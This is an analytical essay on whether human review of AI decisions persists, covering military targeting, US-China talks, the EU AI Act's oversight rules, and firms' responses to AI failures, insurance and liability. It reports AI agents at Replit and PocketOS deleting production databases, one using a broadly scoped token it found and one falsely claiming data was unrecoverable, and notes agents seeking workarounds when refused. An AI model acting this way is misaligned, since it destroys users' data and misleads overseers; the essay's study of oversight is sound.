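Bloomberg reported in the same year that an American operator using Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images and other data, could sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds, and the operator described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Signing off on what an image shows is different from ordering a strike, and other people may check a target later.

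This evidence is thin, consisting mostly of interviews, some anonymous, about two systems that have probably changed since. Armed forces classify the records that would resolve the question, such as how long reviewers took, how many targets they rejected and how many of the people killed had been misidentified. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their argument partly for this reason.

Targeting resembles insurance in that the people harmed by a mistake, here the victims of a mistaken strike, have no say in how long the analyst spends reviewing the target. But soldiers have moral and legal reasons to avoid killing civilians that don't appear in an insurer's accounts.

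### What the United States and China agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that doesn't mention military decisions.

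In an earlier, narrower but firmer agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. Neither agreement has a public mechanism for checking compliance.

Even if what Bessent described were put in writing, an officer would count as involved in the decision whether they approved a target after 20 seconds or spent a day on it. To secure effective review, an agreement would have to specify what the officer must be able to see and do. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying, but neither is likely to share its targeting records.

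### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing, border control and access to essential services, as well as AI in medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

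The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article also requires measures to keep them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

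Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a hospital might comply by monitoring the system and having a way to intervene. The article also sets no minimum rate for detecting errors, so a regulator could find it easier to check that a stop button exists and staff have attended training than to check that anyone would notice a mistake.

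The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The EU or a member state can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers it disproportionate. Authorities are most likely to use such systems in those fields, so the exception could cover most of their use.

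It matters that the two people check separately, because a second checker who sees the first one's approval and goes along with it adds no protection. Even then, two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

The double check has one advantage over most review of AI, which is that false matches may be common among the cases people see. Suppose a camera system scans 50,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000 to a wanted person. If it also correctly matches one wanted person that day, five of its six matches are wrong. People who regularly find errors tend to keep looking for them, so these checkers should stay more alert than someone reviewing an agent that is right 99.9% of the time.

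Under the original Act, Article 14 would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. On that timetable, organisations don't yet have to comply with either the general duty or the double check, so there is no enforcement record to show whether Article 14 leads to effective review or just adds a formal sign-off.

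## Errors, liability and insurance as reasons to keep human review

Where no law requires human review, Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to discourage firms from delegating too much to AI. Several firms have had public failures involving AI since 2025, and their responses are a test of that expectation.

### Amazon after its outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The newspaper cited an email from Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shop. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the report and Amazon's reply that no such rule exists.

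The outages at Amazon are undisputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) counts four severe incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. According to the Financial Times, an internal briefing first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that reference was removed before the meeting.

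Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. By this account, a person already had the chance to check the AI's advice before it affected the live system. A second approver would have helped only if that person knew the wiki was out of date.

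Amazon did reportedly add review, though a different kind from the disputed rule. For 90 days, changes to about 335 critical systems needed two reviews and written documentation, according to NDTV, and had to pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The break-even rule suggests why Amazon might add review there and not everywhere. Suppose each lost order costs $5, so that an outage like the one on 5 March costs $31.5 million, and a second review costs $50 and catches half of the mistakes that would cause such an outage. The review pays for itself if at least one change in 315,000 would cause an outage that bad. The case for a second review is weaker for most of Amazon's other systems, because few of them could do so much damage.

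A smaller failure in December 2025 led to a more lasting change at Amazon. An outage hit a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and says that no customer enquired about the interruption. It still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is the clearest example in Amazon's record of an error leading to more human review, even though the loss was trivial.

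Neither episode slowed Amazon's adoption of AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers that Terkowitz (2026) published in October, urges anyone not yet using AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible.

### Brandwine's case against approval

The 90-day reset would have ended around June 2026. That month Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". As quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Brandwine compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

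Brandwine would rather hold people accountable for their agents. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Fixed rules also prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and further limits depend on the task. The Next Web notes that none of this is foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result, though Brandwine says that telling the agent why it was refused works much better.

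This is consistent with the reset, because two engineers who read one proposed change to the payment system are doing a different job from someone who answers a stream of prompts, and the experiments on monitoring suggest the engineers would do theirs better. The weak part of Brandwine's plan is its reliance on fear of blame. An engineer who will be blamed for an outage has a reason to limit an agent's access beforehand, but can't prevent an error that nothing in the agent's output reveals, so Passi and Singh's warning about responsibility without control applies here too.

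### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent from the programming company Replit deleted live business data belonging to SaaStr, a firm that runs a community for software founders. SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop changing code. The agent could reach the live data because development and production used the same database. It also wrongly told its user that the data couldn't be restored.

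Replit's chief executive responded by promising to separate the two databases automatically, TechTarget reported. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on a development database, so its changes don't directly modify live data once an app is published.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar failure in April 2026. Its founder said Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database and its backups in a single call, causing a 30-hour outage (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered PocketOS's whole account with Railway, its hosting company.

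In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. People who deleted a database through the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every route.

Neither company responded to the failure mainly by having a person approve more actions, and their remedies weaken the financial case for such approval. If an undo window cuts the cost of a wrongful deletion from $500,000 to $5,000, a $3 review that catches 80% of errors stops paying for itself at 99.925% reliability instead of 99.99925%. That may be a good trade, because the window protects against mistakes that a tired reviewer would approve, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion until after the window closes.

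### Klarna's return to people

Customer service at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, got worse gradually. In early 2024 the company announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in a month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", Finextra reported.

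Klarna's reversal was small. Fortune (2025) describes a pilot with two freelance agents. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries, according to CX Dive. One aim of the pilot was to replace some of the thousands of workers at outside contractors. heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that Siemiatkowski also expected Klarna's own staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year. The new agents answered customers themselves, so Klarna returned a little of the work to people without adding human review of the chatbot's answers.

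These cases show that firms respond to failures, but not how often failure corrects over-delegation. The public learned of them because someone leaked documents, an angry customer posted online or a chief executive gave an interview. A firm that dropped review and suffered no loss has no incident to report, and one whose losses went unnoticed has reasons not to disclose them. It is also unclear whether review of Amazon's critical systems had declined before the March outages.

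### Did the careful company win?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for the natural check is the self-driving market, where Waymo outlasted less cautious rivals. But accidents contributed to that result, which complicates the evidence.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's safety driver had been watching a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Because the driver was there to review the car's driving, the crash is better evidence against ineffective review than against removing review.

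In October 2023, a San Francisco robotaxi from which Cruise had removed the safety driver hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

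Later events mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Waymo has extended its lead. They left Tesla's fate open, and it began paid robotaxi rides only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. That August, a Florida jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system.

But Waymo also opened a driverless service to the public years before its American rivals. It gained commercially by making human review unnecessary, as the argument for ever more delegation would lead us to expect. Waymo had a long head start and Alphabet's money as well, and a comparison of four companies can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of its caution.

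Car crashes are also unusually easy to trace. Police attend, cameras record the scene, and a regulator can withdraw a permit. If an AI agent wrongly rejects a thousand job applicants, they may never learn that software was involved.

### What the courts make a deployer pay

Liability can make up for some of that by charging a firm for harm to other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but it applied the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers.

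California has barred a similar defence by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The effect of these rules on a firm's decision depends on how many victims claim, and few people would go to a tribunal over C$650. In the earlier example, an error cost $5,000, the firm bore $500 of that, and break-even reliability was 99.25%. If victims recover the other $4,500 in one case out of ten, the firm's expected loss per error rises to $950 and break-even reliability to about 99.6%. Break-even reliability reaches 99.925% only if every victim recovers in full.

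Negligence law wouldn't preserve human review indefinitely either. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is close to the break-even rule, but it counts everyone's losses. Courts seldom do this calculation, but a firm that drops review after its agent passes that higher break-even point would have a reasonable defence.

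Courts punish lawyers for failing to check AI output. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The ruling made headlines worldwide, but lawyers kept making the mistake, which takes minutes to catch. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions about such fabrications. Lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period, so the rate per filing may have fallen.

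The European Union is shifting more liability to manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost private data, but businesses can't claim for their own losses, so the directive wouldn't help a firm in PocketOS's position. It also gives a firm that only uses an agent little new reason to review the agent's work, because the firm usually isn't the agent's manufacturer.

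### Insurers

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose an error costs a firm $500,000, but its insurer pays everything above $25,000. The break-even reliability for a $3 review that catches 80% of errors falls from 99.99925% to 99.985%, so the firm can tolerate twenty times as many errors before review is worth its cost. The insurer will therefore want either to exclude such losses or to charge for covering them.

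Some insurers have moved to exclude AI-related losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. These exclusions apply to claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. If a firm's AI agent deleted the firm's own database, the firm would normally claim under a different policy.

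If a firm's insurance policy excludes errors made by AI, the firm bears the whole loss from them, which gives it a stronger reason to keep human review. The exclusion can also leave victims uncompensated if the firm has too little money.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a start-up, offers policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a system performs worse than it did when first assessed. Such insurers have to measure reliability before setting a price, and could charge less to firms with better controls. Many cyber insurers similarly began to require extra login checks after ransomware claims surged around 2020.

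But insurers would have no special reason to require human review. An underwriter who believed Anthropic's comparison of its automated check with human testers would give the discount for the automated check.

### Losses that most firms never see

Suppose a firm's agent takes 50,000 actions a year and makes one $10 million mistake per million actions. Reviewing every action at $3 each costs $150,000 a year. If reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes, review prevents an average of $400,000 in losses a year, so the firm should keep it.

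A firm that drops review has a 95% chance of getting through the first year without such a mistake, and a 61% chance of getting through ten. If it gets through ten, it has saved $1.5 million and looks better run than its careful competitors. Minor errors give it no warning if they have different causes from the large one. Dropping review may even be rational for a firm with only $2 million to lose, because it can't pay the other $8 million. Review would save that firm an average of $80,000 a year of its own money and cost it $150,000.

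An insurer is in a better position to learn because, if it covered a thousand such firms, it would see about fifty of these mistakes a year. That would be enough to discover which controls prevent them and to raise premiums for firms that lack those controls. But the insurer can't learn this if its policies exclude these losses.

Pooling also works badly if the firms all use the same model, because a single faulty update could cause hundreds of claims in the same week. Insurers cite this risk of simultaneous losses as a main reason for their caution about AI agents. It's also the kind of failure that would be hardest to predict from a firm's own good record, or even from an insurer's.
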